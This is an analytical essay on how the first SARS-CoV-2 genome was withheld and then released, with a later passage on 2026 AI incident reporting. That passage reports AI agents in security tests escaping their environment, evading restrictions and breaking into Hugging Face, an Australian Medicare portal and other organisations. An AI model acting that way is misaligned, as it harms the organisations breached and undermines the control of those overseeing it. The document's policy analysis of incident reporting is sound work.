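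| Who had the genome | By what date | Days until Zhang's sequence was public (11 January) | Days until the state laboratories' release (12 January) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Medicals (most of it) | 27 December | 15 | 16 |
| Lili Ren (nearly all of it) | 28 December | 14 | 15 |
| BGI | 29 December | 13 | 14 |
| Wuhan Institute of Virology | 2 January | 9 | 10 |
| China CDC | 3 January | 8 | 9 |
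| Zhang Yongzhen | 5 January | 6 | 7 |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. The US government has a record of Ren's submission. The date for Vision Medicals comes from Caixin, a post that appears to be by an employee, and enquiries by the Associated Press. In an analysis quoted by the partisan blog Hot Air in *Chinese Virologist Submitted Genetic Sequence for the Coronavirus in December 2019* (2024), the virologist Jesse Bloom points out that no sequence verified as a company's work from December 2019 has surfaced publicly. Kang says that the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences had decoded the virus by 5 January, but he was writing before Ren's submission became known. The academy had nearly all of the sequence a week earlier, and 5 January is probably when it reported its result to the government.

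### The ban on publishing

On 1 January an official from the health commission of Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, telephoned a genomics company and told it to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy those it had, an employee told Caixin. Two days later the National Health Commission sent a confidential notice to laboratories across the country.

The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained the notice by suing the US State Department and published a machine translation in *Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows*. Under the notice, laboratories had to give their samples to institutions designated by the government or destroy them "on the spot". Nobody could release information to outsiders without authorisation, and the Commission threatened to deal severely with anyone who disobeyed. Caixin's reporters, who also saw the notice, found that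 it did not name the designated institutions.

Commission officials later gave two reasons, according to the Associated Press article *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak*. They wanted to prevent an accidental release of an unknown pathogen, and they had asked four state laboratories to identify it at the same time so that the results would be consistent.

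Safety justifies moving samples to secure laboratories, and Chinese law already required approval for experiments on dangerous new viruses. But a sequence is text and cannot infect anyone, so safety does not explain why laboratories could not publish it. The need to check results is a better reason for waiting. In 2003, official insistence that a bacterium caused SARS had kept a correct finding quiet, and a wrong announcement in 2020 could also have misled doctors. Dale Fisher, a Singapore physician who visited China with a WHO delegation that February, described the delay as more like "appropriate verification" in TIME's *The Chinese Scientist Who Sequenced the First COVID-19 Genome Speaks Out*.

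That explanation is weaker after the first few days. By 7 January a team at Wuhan University had also sequenced the virus and found that its result matched Shi's. China CDC experts still said they did not trust Shi's findings and had to verify her data before she could publish. The state laboratories released nothing for another five days.

Some scientists suspected that the motive for the ban was credit. Li Yize, a coronavirus researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that China CDC researchers "wanted to take all the credit". Six people familiar with the agency described fierce internal competition and said the agency promoted staff according to their papers in prestigious journals. The ban did protect the agency from being scooped while it prepared its own results, but these accounts do not prove that anyone drafted the notice to protect a paper, and Li was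 not an insider.

### GenBank's unanswered request

GenBank's staff gave Ren's submission the usual review, which covered "technical, but not scientific or public health" details, according to a US health official's letter quoted in South China Morning Post's *China delayed publication of Covid-19 gene sequence in early days of pandemic*. On 31 December they asked Ren to resubmit the sequence with the missing technical information. The deadline was 14 January, according to VOA's *Chinese Researcher Submitted COVID Virus Sequence*. Ren did not reply, and on 16 January GenBank deleted the submission from its queue.

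GenBank's review was never meant to find dangerous viruses. The database holds an enormous number of records, and computers do much of the screening. Mueller's *Before the coronavirus pandemic, overlooked clues from Chinese scientists* quotes the virologist Jeremy Kamil, who compared Ren's submission to an ambulance stuck in traffic and asked why it had gone through the same process as the sequence of a new snail. Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research replied to this kind of criticism that the reviewer could not have connected the sequence to an outbreak that nobody had yet reported.

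Andersen is right about 28 December, but by 31 December, when GenBank asked for corrections, ProMED had already circulated news of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. A reviewer who knew of that alert and had checked the sample's source might have connected the two. An automatic comparison with known dangerous viruses could also have flagged the sequence, but it would have produced false alarms, because GenBank already held hundreds of SARS-related sequences, most of them presumably from ordinary research. GenBank would also have needed a rule for publishing an urgent but incomplete sequence. Andersen suggested releasing it marked as preliminary.

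Nobody has explained why Ren did not answer GenBank's request, and she did not respond to Mueller's request for comment. The Commission issued its ban three days after GenBank wrote to her, so she may have been unable to reply without permission. Her group's sequence appeared on GISAID on 12 January, along with those from the other state laboratories, and she sent GenBank a corrected version in early February. Both dates fit that explanation.

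Republicans on a US House committee made the submission public in January 2024. They said it showed why nobody could trust facts or data from the Chinese government. The submission contradicts the official Chinese timeline, in which scientists did not identify the virus until early January. But it also shows that a scientist at a Chinese state institute tried to publish the genome in an American database four days after the patient's sample was collected, before the national ban. In House Energy and Commerce Republicans' *After Uncovering Earliest-Known SARS-CoV-2 Sequence, E&C Republicans Press NIH* (2024), the committee asked for any other early coronavirus sequences that GenBank had received but not posted.

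### Zhang's decision on the runway

Zhang told the National Health Commission about his result on 5 January. He warned that the virus resembled SARS and probably spread through the air passages, and his centre recommended precautions in public places. On 8 January he repeated his advice to senior health officials over dinner in Wuhan.

Zhang had also uploaded the genome to GenBank on 5 January. Accounts differ on why it remained hidden for a week. Kang writes that it was awaiting review, and Zhang told TIME that a review could take days or weeks. According to Quartz, Zhang had not made the sequence public because of the tense political climate. Both may be true, since a submission awaiting review would have let him share the genome without openly defying the ban.

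On the morning of 11 January, Zhang was on a plane about to leave Shanghai when Edward Holmes, a University of Sydney virologist who worked with him, called and asked to release the genome. Zhang asked for a minute to think and then agreed. Holmes posted it on Virological, the open discussion site, while Zhang was in the air. A source close to the team told the South China Morning Post that the purpose was to have tests ready before millions of people travelled for the Lunar New Year.

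Many accounts date the release to 10 January, the date at the top of the post. When it was morning on 11 January in Shanghai, it was still the evening of 10 January in New York but already 11 January in Sydney, so the time difference does not explain why Holmes's text has the earlier date.

In *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome*, Holmes (2020) invited anyone to download, share, use and analyse the data. He asked people to contact the team if they wanted to publish journal articles based on it. Users did not have to register or sign a contract. GenBank published Zhang's version the next day.

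### Why the state laboratories followed

Before the post, each state laboratory could wait without losing credit to the others, because the ban applied to all of them. Once Zhang's genome was public, waiting no longer kept the genome secret, and the state laboratories could no longer be first. They could still earn credit by releasing genomes from more patients, but they would earn less the longer they waited. Officials also had to explain why the world had received the genome from one professor's team before receiving anything from the government.

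Within hours, the National Health Commission announced that it would share the genome with WHO. China CDC, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences worked through the night to review their sequences, collect patient data and get the Commission's approval, according to documents obtained by the Associated Press. They released the sequences on GISAID on 12 January. Since the work took only one night, they had evidently been waiting for permission.

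The government might have released a genome soon anyway. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the discovery of a new coronavirus on 8 January, and Chinese state media confirmed it the next day. By 9 January, a laboratory in Thailand had part of the genome from a traveller from Wuhan, so a foreign team could have published a sequence before long. Zhang's post probably brought the official release forward by days, though nobody outside the Commission knows how long it intended to wait.

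### GISAID's claim to have been first

GISAID says that the state released the genome first. In *Data availability, 21 March 2023* (2023), its statement on the Wuhan market data, it wrote that China CDC had made genomes available through GISAID shortly after midnight Universal Time on 10 January. That was about 8 a.m. in Beijing, roughly a day before Holmes's post. According to Quartz, a CNN documentary and a major vaccine paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* included GISAID's version of events.

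GISAID's database lists a submission date of 10 January, but a laboratory can submit a sequence before GISAID publishes it, and a Hong Kong government statement suggests this happened. At 3.33 p.m. on 12 January, the Centre for Health Protection's *CHP provides update on latest progress on cluster of pneumonia cases* (2020) announced that Chinese institutions had uploaded the sequences and that GISAID would publish them once it had finished checking them. Hong Kong's public health laboratory, a registered GISAID user, had not yet obtained the sequence. If GISAID had released one two days earlier, the laboratory would have had good reason to download it immediately.

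Other evidence counts against GISAID. Researchers on Twitter did not discuss the genome before 11 January, and many scientists who worked on the virus early told *Science* that they did not remember getting the genome from GISAID. GISAID responded with a screenshot of messages exchanged with WHO about the virus, but the messages do not mention sharing a genome. GISAID also stated that China CDC released the data less than 48 hours after obtaining its first sequences, but the agency's internal data give 3 January as the date of its sequence.

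On this evidence, Holmes's post was very probably first. GISAID could strengthen its case by publishing its download logs from 10 and 11 January. The dispute has lasted partly because GISAID's reputation depends on the idea that laboratories will share data early if they trust its terms. A state agency's release on 10 January would be a prominent example of such sharing. Enserink (2023), in *Dispute simmers over who first shared SARS-CoV-2's genome*, reported scientists' suspicion that GISAID was rewriting history. Bedford and Neher repeated that charge in February 2026.

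### What WHO told the public and what its officials said in private

Throughout January, WHO praised China for a quick response and thanked it for sharing the genome "immediately". In its 12 January notice, *COVID-19* (2020), WHO said it was "reassured" by the quality of the investigation in Wuhan and by China's commitment to share information regularly. It also reported no infections among health workers and no clear evidence that the virus passed between people.

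The Associated Press obtained recordings of internal WHO meetings in which officials sounded much less satisfied. Maria Van Kerkhove, later WHO's technical lead for COVID-19, said they had "very minimal information". Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, complained that the government was giving WHO news only 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. After *The Wall Street Journal* reported the new virus before WHO had announced it, another official said WHO looked "doubly, incredibly stupid". Michael Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, objected that two or three weeks into the event it still had no laboratory diagnosis or breakdown of patients by age, sex or place. He wanted to press China harder because he feared a repeat of SARS.

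The recordings suggest that WHO officials praised China to get more information. They worried about losing access and about getting Chinese scientists into trouble. Ryan conceded that China was providing the minimum the law required. Some of the praise was sincere, since WHO's experts thought Chinese scientists had decoded the virus very well. WHO officials declined to answer questions because the Associated Press could not give them the recordings or transcripts without exposing its sources.

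WHO could have criticized China publicly. As Ryan reminded his colleagues, it had rebuked Tanzania four months earlier for withholding information about suspected Ebola. Adam Kamradt-Scott, a global health professor at the University of Sydney, thought that too much pressure could have got WHO expelled from China, but he also said that its praise of China had damaged its credibility.

Praising China seems to have gained WHO fairly little when it mattered most. On 20 January China let a small WHO team into Wuhan for two days, but the team could not get data showing how the cases were connected. A public rebuke might have gained even less. But WHO did not have to say it was reassured to keep talking to Beijing. It could have listed the missing data without accusing anyone. Governments reading WHO's 12 January notice had no way of knowing that its staff considered the information inadequate.

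### What the genome made possible within days

The release first helped identify a patient in Thailand. On 8 January officials at an airport had stopped a woman from Wuhan who had a fever and a sore throat. Supaporn Wacharapluesadee's team at Chulalongkorn University found that the woman had a new coronavirus and sequenced part of its genome by the next day. Supaporn could not show that it was the virus from Wuhan because she had nothing to compare it with. When Zhang's sequence appeared, it matched her partial sequence 100%. Thailand informed WHO the same day, and WHO announced the case on 13 January.

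The Thai case then changed the response inside China. On 14 January Ma Xiaowei, head of the National Health Commission, told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference to prepare for a pandemic. The Commission later confirmed that it had called the meeting because of the Thai case and the approaching holiday travel. China CDC sent out test kits, and the authorities relaxed the criteria for confirming a case. Wuhan, which had reported no new cases for almost two weeks, recorded 4 new cases on 17 January, 17 on 18 January and 136 on 19 January.

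Other laboratories could now finish designing tests, as Corman's team in Berlin did by 13 January. Within a week of the post, several Chinese companies said they had developed test kits, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese laboratory that first shared coronavirus genome with world ordered to close*. China CDC had begun designing its kits from its own sequence on about 6 January, so the release mattered most to laboratories that the ban had kept from seeing a sequence.

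Moderna used the code for the virus's spike protein to design its vaccine within two days of the sequence appearing on GenBank, according to Bloom, as quoted in Dillinger's *Genetic sequence of coronavirus was submitted to US database*.

### What two more weeks might have changed

Bloom argues that if GenBank had published Ren's sequence in December, vaccine makers could have started work about two weeks earlier. He points out that the vaccines later saved thousands of lives a week in the United States alone, so an earlier start could have saved many more.

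Releasing the genome earlier would probably have brought vaccination forward by two weeks at most. Companies had little reason to design a vaccine before they knew of an outbreak, and the world first heard about the one in Wuhan on 30 and 31 December. Counting from 31 December, the delay until Zhang's release was 11 days. As Andersen notes, Ren's sequence could not prove on its own that the new virus was making people ill, though that would have been a reasonable guess. An earlier design would have brought vaccination forward by the same number of days only if trials, approvals and manufacturing had all happened earlier too. Some gain still seems likely, because Moderna began work as soon as it had the sequence.

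With earlier tests, Supaporn would have identified her patient perhaps one or two days sooner, and other countries could have begun testing travellers from Wuhan in the first week of January. About 600 more people became infected in the week after three state laboratories had full sequences, according to Kang. Not all of those infections can be attributed to the delay in releasing the genome, since most were presumably in Wuhan, where the authorities already had it.

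Stopping the spread in Wuhan depended more on knowing whether people were infecting one another, which researchers could not determine from the genome. Zhang concluded from the virus's resemblance to SARS that it was probably contagious. Some China CDC researchers had much the same genetic evidence, but they saw an unusual spike protein, noticed that Wuhan was reporting no new cases, and concluded that the virus did not spread easily between people.

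The better evidence came from patients, but officials were suppressing or missing much of it. In late December doctors in Wuhan were seeing patients who had never been to the market, and medical staff were falling ill. But two teams of experts sent from Beijing looked for severe pneumonia in people with links to the market, so they missed milder cases and people infected elsewhere. Hospitals could not confirm a case until a laboratory in Beijing had sequenced the sample. Police had also punished eight doctors for spreading rumours, which discouraged others from speaking. On 12 January Yuen Kwok-yung's team in Shenzhen found the virus in six members of one family and, according to Yuen, told China CDC, but the agency's internal count did not include the six.

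Ma told provincial officials on 14 January that clusters of cases suggested the virus could spread between people. The next day, a China CDC official said on television that the risk of sustained transmission was low. The government did not publicly confirm transmission between people until 20 January, and more than 3,000 people became infected in the six days after Ma's warning. One modelling study, cited by TIME, estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases if it had imposed its lockdown measures one week earlier, and 86% fewer if it had imposed them two weeks earlier. The study modelled earlier restrictions, so its figures do not measure the effect of publishing the genome earlier.

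Some experts thought the six-day delay was reasonable. Ray Yip, who once ran the US CDC's office in China, said officials had acted correctly in private even if they had said the wrong things in public. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, warned that a premature alarm could damage officials' credibility. These arguments are more persuasive for a day or two than for six days of public reassurance while officials prepared in secret for a pandemic. Other governments might also have wasted any extra time. The United States had nearly two months to prepare after 20 January, but it failed to build up medical supplies and distributed faulty test kits.

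### What happened to Zhang

On 12 January, the day after the post, the Shanghai Health Commission ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification", and it closed the next day. A source at the centre told the South China Morning Post that officials had given no specific reason and had not answered four requests to reopen. The newspaper could not establish whether the closure was a punishment for publishing, but three people told the Associated Press that the post had angered China CDC officials.

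Zhang described the episode more mildly. He told TIME that officials might have doubted his team could sequence the virus so quickly, so it was normal for them to check the laboratory. He denied that it had been closed for long. His colleague Fan Wu said the team had screened more than 30,000 viral samples between late January and April. Zhang had reason to be careful in an interview, since he still depended on Chinese officials for his work. But the two accounts may describe different periods, because the newspaper's anonymous source spoke before the team had done most of that screening.

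Zhang received scientific credit despite releasing the genome early. *Nature* published his team's paper on 3 February 2020 and later named him among the ten people who had shaped science that year. He did have difficulties with institutions in China. People who know him told CNN's McCarthy and Xiong that he had faced a series of unprecedented obstacles in his career since 2020.

In April 2024 the Shanghai Public Health Clinical Center shut Zhang's team out of its laboratory, citing planned renovations. Think Global Health reports that the centre was evicting the team after its collaboration agreement with Zhang had expired. An expired agreement is an ordinary reason for an eviction, and the four years since Zhang posted the genome make it harder to establish a direct link between the two events. Zhang spent two nights sleeping outside the building in protest, and many people in China expressed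 sympathy online. That Wednesday he said that his team could return "for the time being", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientist who first shared Covid-19 genome data sparks sympathy*. Chemistry World's *Chinese scientist who published Sars-CoV-2 genome without approval regains access to lab* described the dispute as apparently resolved, though the agreement to let normal research resume was tentative.

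## How AI developers and governments share findings in 2026

An AI developer in 2026 usually needs no permission to publish a finding, unlike the Chinese laboratories that needed official permission to publish the coronavirus genome in January 2020. The law also seldom requires the developer to tell anyone. It can share the finding with competitors through an industry body, report it to a government, warn the people affected, or post it on its website.

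These channels were used in several incidents that year. In the best documented one, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### An agreement among six developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that build the most capable AI models. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share findings about serious risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

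Forum members share information about weaknesses in models, such as ways around a safeguard, and about threats, such as groups trying to get into a model or tamper with it. They also share information about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Members may use the information they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. A company that learns of a new way around a competitor's safeguard may test its own model for the same weakness and fix it, but may not use the information to make its product more attractive to customers. The laboratories that looked for the SARS virus accepted a similar limit. The Forum also had to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, which restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves.

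The Forum reports that sharing led to concrete improvements in safety and security at member companies during the first year. It doesn't give any examples, the number of findings, or the typical delay between a discovery and the warning to other members. Members have a good reason to keep the details secret, but the Forum could publish the number and the typical delay without revealing any finding. Until it does, outsiders have no evidence that the agreement works beyond the Forum's own statement.

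The agreement also leaves out most of the industry. Its six members do not include Hugging Face or any Chinese developer. The Forum defends the narrow scope by arguing that a precise mandate avoids too many trivial warnings and brings together the specialists who can act on warnings. It wants to add other leading developers and is exploring exchanges with governments.

People outside the companies also find flaws, but they often have trouble getting their reports to developers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report. Some post their discovery on social media instead. A researcher who reaches one developer must start again with the next, because developers ask for different information and follow different rules about passing it on. The Forum's agreement could reduce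 that work if the developer that receives the report forwards it to the other five, but the researcher can't make it do so.

### What the law makes reportable

Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to an authority: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California gives developers 15 days to report one after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will give them 72 hours once its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

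These deadlines matter less than the definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) explains that all three laws define it identically, as one of four kinds of event. Three of the four require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must have deceived its developer to evade the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

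Arnold and Llerena apply these conditions to the Hugging Face intrusion, using what was public in July. OpenAI's agents evaded restrictions, but it was unclear whether they deceived anyone, since they may simply have tried every means of completing their task. The second condition was arguably met, because the test was designed to measure skill at cyberattacks in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The last condition is the hardest to satisfy, because the damage was limited and nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report the intrusion. Even if it had one, a report would have needed little more than a date and a short summary.

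Their main objection is that the laws assume a developer can judge an incident before reporting it. A developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen, until somebody has investigated, and a report is meant to start that investigation. They want the law to cover unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology, and security failures, even if no one has been harmed.

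The Forum takes nearly the opposite view. It warns that broad definitions would give authorities too many minor reports, and it would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It also fears that a company might stop telling competitors about a problem if that meant it had to tell a regulator too. The worry about volume is reasonable, as WHO's experience of screening outbreak news shows. But the Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, and a reporting trigger can be precise without requiring deaths. For example, a rule that companies must report when an AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission would be easy to apply and would cover the Hugging Face case.

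The two sides are closer on timing. The Forum objects to short deadlines that a company could meet only if it already knew the cause. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law could require just a basic notice at first, with details later, when a full report would interfere with repairs.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission and member states can share this information with countries outside the EU with which they have confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to arrange such an agreement. They are puzzled that some American states have restricted their officials from sharing what companies tell them about models in internal use, which can keep a report from going beyond the first office that receives it.

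### Why companies avoid writing incidents down

A company can share only the incidents it has recorded, and lawyers have reason to discourage keeping such records. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, in the hope that companies and governments would build their own collections and exchange them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he admits that after eight years they have largely not done so.

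He blames liability. A person suing a company for damages must show harm, and a court can order the company to hand over internal records. A frank account of what an AI system did wrong, and why, would help the claimant's lawyers. The risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction while about two thousand similar suits were pending. Many companies therefore collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports, without calling them incidents.

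McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn each incident into new engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make the company's own products safer, but it would help other developers much less because they would never see the account of what went wrong. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, since governments have handled reports of software flaws for decades and the politics are easier than for product safety. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and open a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures.

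### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect reports from companies that have agreed to submit them. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition formed within days of the Hugging Face disclosure, released a draft of SAFE for comment on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation, which now runs the alliance, says contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face worked on the draft.

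Members would report any case in which an AI system enters an outside system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects it has no authority to do so. They would also report some near misses and keep the records an investigator would need. Under the draft, as quoted in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a model's belief that it was in a simulation may explain an incident but "does not remove the duty to report it".

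The draft sets these time limits:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Warn affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Tell customers of a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours |
| Send a confidential report to SAFE | 4 business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. It is modeled on NASA's reporting system for aviation but lacks two of its main features. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes reporting his own mistake after he misheard a controller and clipped restricted airspace. He got limited immunity for filing promptly, and his report went to NASA, which can't punish pilots and doesn't employ them. SAFE can't offer such immunity, and its own members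 would run it, with governments admitted only as observers.

To make up for the missing public body, Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential but publishing their lessons by default, with narrow exceptions that expire. The company whose system failed could correct errors and point out dangers, but it would not be the only judge of whether publication was safe. Publishing the lessons would help developers that are not members. The proposal does not give companies a reason to report, however, and Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, doubted that lawmakers would grant AI companies immunity after the summer's incidents. Accascina replied only that SAFE would at least provide a common record.

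Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies wanted to share. But the companies whose agents caused the summer's incidents had not joined the alliance. Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a member, and in October Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that Google and Meta were also absent. Asked about OpenAI, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, pointed to the hundreds of companies waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. Adding those companies would not make up for the missing developers, because a member such as Hugging Face can report what an agent did to it but often cannot know whose agent it was.

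### Hugging Face speaks first

The agents reached the public internet on 8 July 2026 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without help from OpenAI.

On 16 July, Hugging Face told users that an autonomous AI system had gained access to some of its internal datasets and credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It had informed law enforcement but did not know who was responsible or which AI model the attacker had used.

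OpenAI then got in touch as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Its report dates this to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July. The two companies were therefore discussing the break-in before either knew that OpenAI's agents had carried it out.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Other details also matched, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own models were probably responsible. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

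According to these dates, OpenAI informed Hugging Face nine days after the first compromise. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* gives roughly ten days, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI took nearly all of that time to make the connection, then went public a day later. Its delay was a failure to notice, unlike that of the Chinese state laboratories in 2020, and the company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

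Hugging Face's notice was useful before anyone had identified the source of the attack, as an outbreak alert can be. Besides giving advice on tokens, it urged other companies to have an open-weight model ready, meaning one that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the material, so it switched to an open-weight model. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models.

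### Five weeks for the details

OpenAI's first statement (OpenAI, 2026) was explicitly preliminary. Arnold and Llerena listed questions it left unanswered, including how well OpenAI had secured the test, how it detected the breach, how long detection took, and whether similar incidents had happened before. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more information. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would not answer journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. A spokesperson promised a technical report after the review but gave no date.

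Hugging Face published its own detailed account of the incident in late July. OpenAI's reply at that stage was seven bullet points long (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI said that one of the models, which it had at first described as "pre-release", was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It promised to contact the owners of the services directly.

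OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement. The report was 37 pages long, according to Fortune (2026), and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published 91 pages on the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which covers the intrusion but not any earlier warning signs or the days when OpenAI was working out what had happened. Readers must therefore rely mainly on OpenAI's own account to judge whether it should have noticed sooner.

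A company can reasonably take five weeks to establish how a complicated incident happened, but this case shows that it can send a first notice within a day, when its investigation has barely begun. That supports Arnold and Llerena's two-step report and answers much of the Forum's worry about deadlines.

### Anthropic checks its own tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest incident happened in April, 91 to 120 days before the disclosure.

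In a comment on the CircleID article, Flores claims that Anthropic did not examine its own logs until OpenAI had gone public. If he is right, Anthropic searched its records, found the breaches and announced them within nine days of OpenAI's statement of 21 July. The earlier delay would then have happened for the same reason as OpenAI's, because nobody had looked. OpenAI's public statement would also have served as a warning to a direct competitor, which is what the Forum's private agreement is meant to provide. However, a reader's comment is weak evidence, and Anthropic may have had other reasons to check.

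### The email to Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files, including non-public ones, on a portal that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI identified the incident in August, during a review of past activity that it began after the Hugging Face intrusion. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

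This time, Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and the mailbox, and said he had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the delay was partly due to the size of the review, which covered 50 petabytes of data and required people to examine the material that AI had flagged as suspicious. That explains why OpenAI found the breach only in August, but not the wait from then until 10 September. Lehane accepted that the company should have been much faster.

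The table below compares the three cases. Where a source gives only the month, the table shows the shortest and longest possible intervals from the first access.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's earliest breach | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access | 11 July | April | June |
| Developer identifies its role | 20 July (9 days) | Unclear | August (32–91 days) |
| Developer tells those affected | 20 July (9 days) | Unclear | 10 September (72–101 days) |
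| First public notice | 16 July, by Hugging Face (5 days) | 30 July, by Anthropic (91–120 days) | By mid-October |
| Developer's first public statement | 21 July (10 days) | 30 July (91–120 days) | By mid-October |

The best measure of a company's willingness to share is the time between identifying an incident and telling those affected, because it excludes the time when the company did not know. OpenAI took less than a day in the Hugging Face incident and between 10 and 40 days in the Medicare incident. Some of this difference may be due to what the affected parties already knew. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, was in contact with OpenAI and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. Australia knew nothing about the Medicare incident. The chance that the truth would come out anyway, *p* in the example of ten trading countries, was therefore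 close to one for Hugging Face and much lower for Medicare. Two incidents are too few to establish that OpenAI responded to that difference, and a backlog of cases in the review could have caused the same delay.

SAFE's draft would have set a firmer limit. If OpenAI had been a member and the four business days had started when it identified the Medicare breach, its confidential report would have been due by 4 September, even if it identified the breach as late as 31 August. OpenAI wrote to Australia six days after that date.

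### Governments ask to hear sooner

On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that his country and others had asked the main AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert the affected organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred.

He did not commit to a time limit, and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. Without a limit, a company that promises to report once it is confident can decide how long to take to become confident. The 24-hour limit in the International Health Regulations has the same weakness. Lehane pointed out that some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to know at once, so a company that serves both may disappoint one of them. A short notice followed by a full report would largely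 solve this too.

OpenAI says it would support a legal duty to report and, eventually, international standards like those for software flaws. It is working out formal reporting procedures with Australia. When it finds an incident in its review of past activity, it lets the affected organisation decide whether to be named. If the organisation prefers not to be, OpenAI publishes a general description. This protects the victim from embarrassment, but other organisations may struggle to tell from a general description whether they face the same danger.

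Some governments also have arrangements that do not depend on an incident. The United States and Britain can test certain models before release, which lets them discover dangerous capabilities themselves. Singapore's October agreement with Anthropic covers exchanges on testing and incident response, but not access to unreleased models.

Governments have also begun to build a channel among themselves. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November. The channel could carry an urgent warning between governments whose companies share little with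 each other. But each government can pass on only what it knows, and American law might not have required OpenAI to report even the intrusion at Hugging Face.

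## What carries over from outbreaks to AI, and what does not

Some of the channels for sharing AI findings in 2026 resemble those for outbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement works somewhat like the closed network of SARS laboratories, and American incident laws look like a narrow version of the International Health Regulations (IHR). But similar rules could produce different results if AI companies withhold information for different reasons than scientists and governments do. The table compares the seven outbreak cases.

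| Case | Who may release the finding | How fast it travels | What the releaser gains and risks | Who may reuse it | Who can block it |
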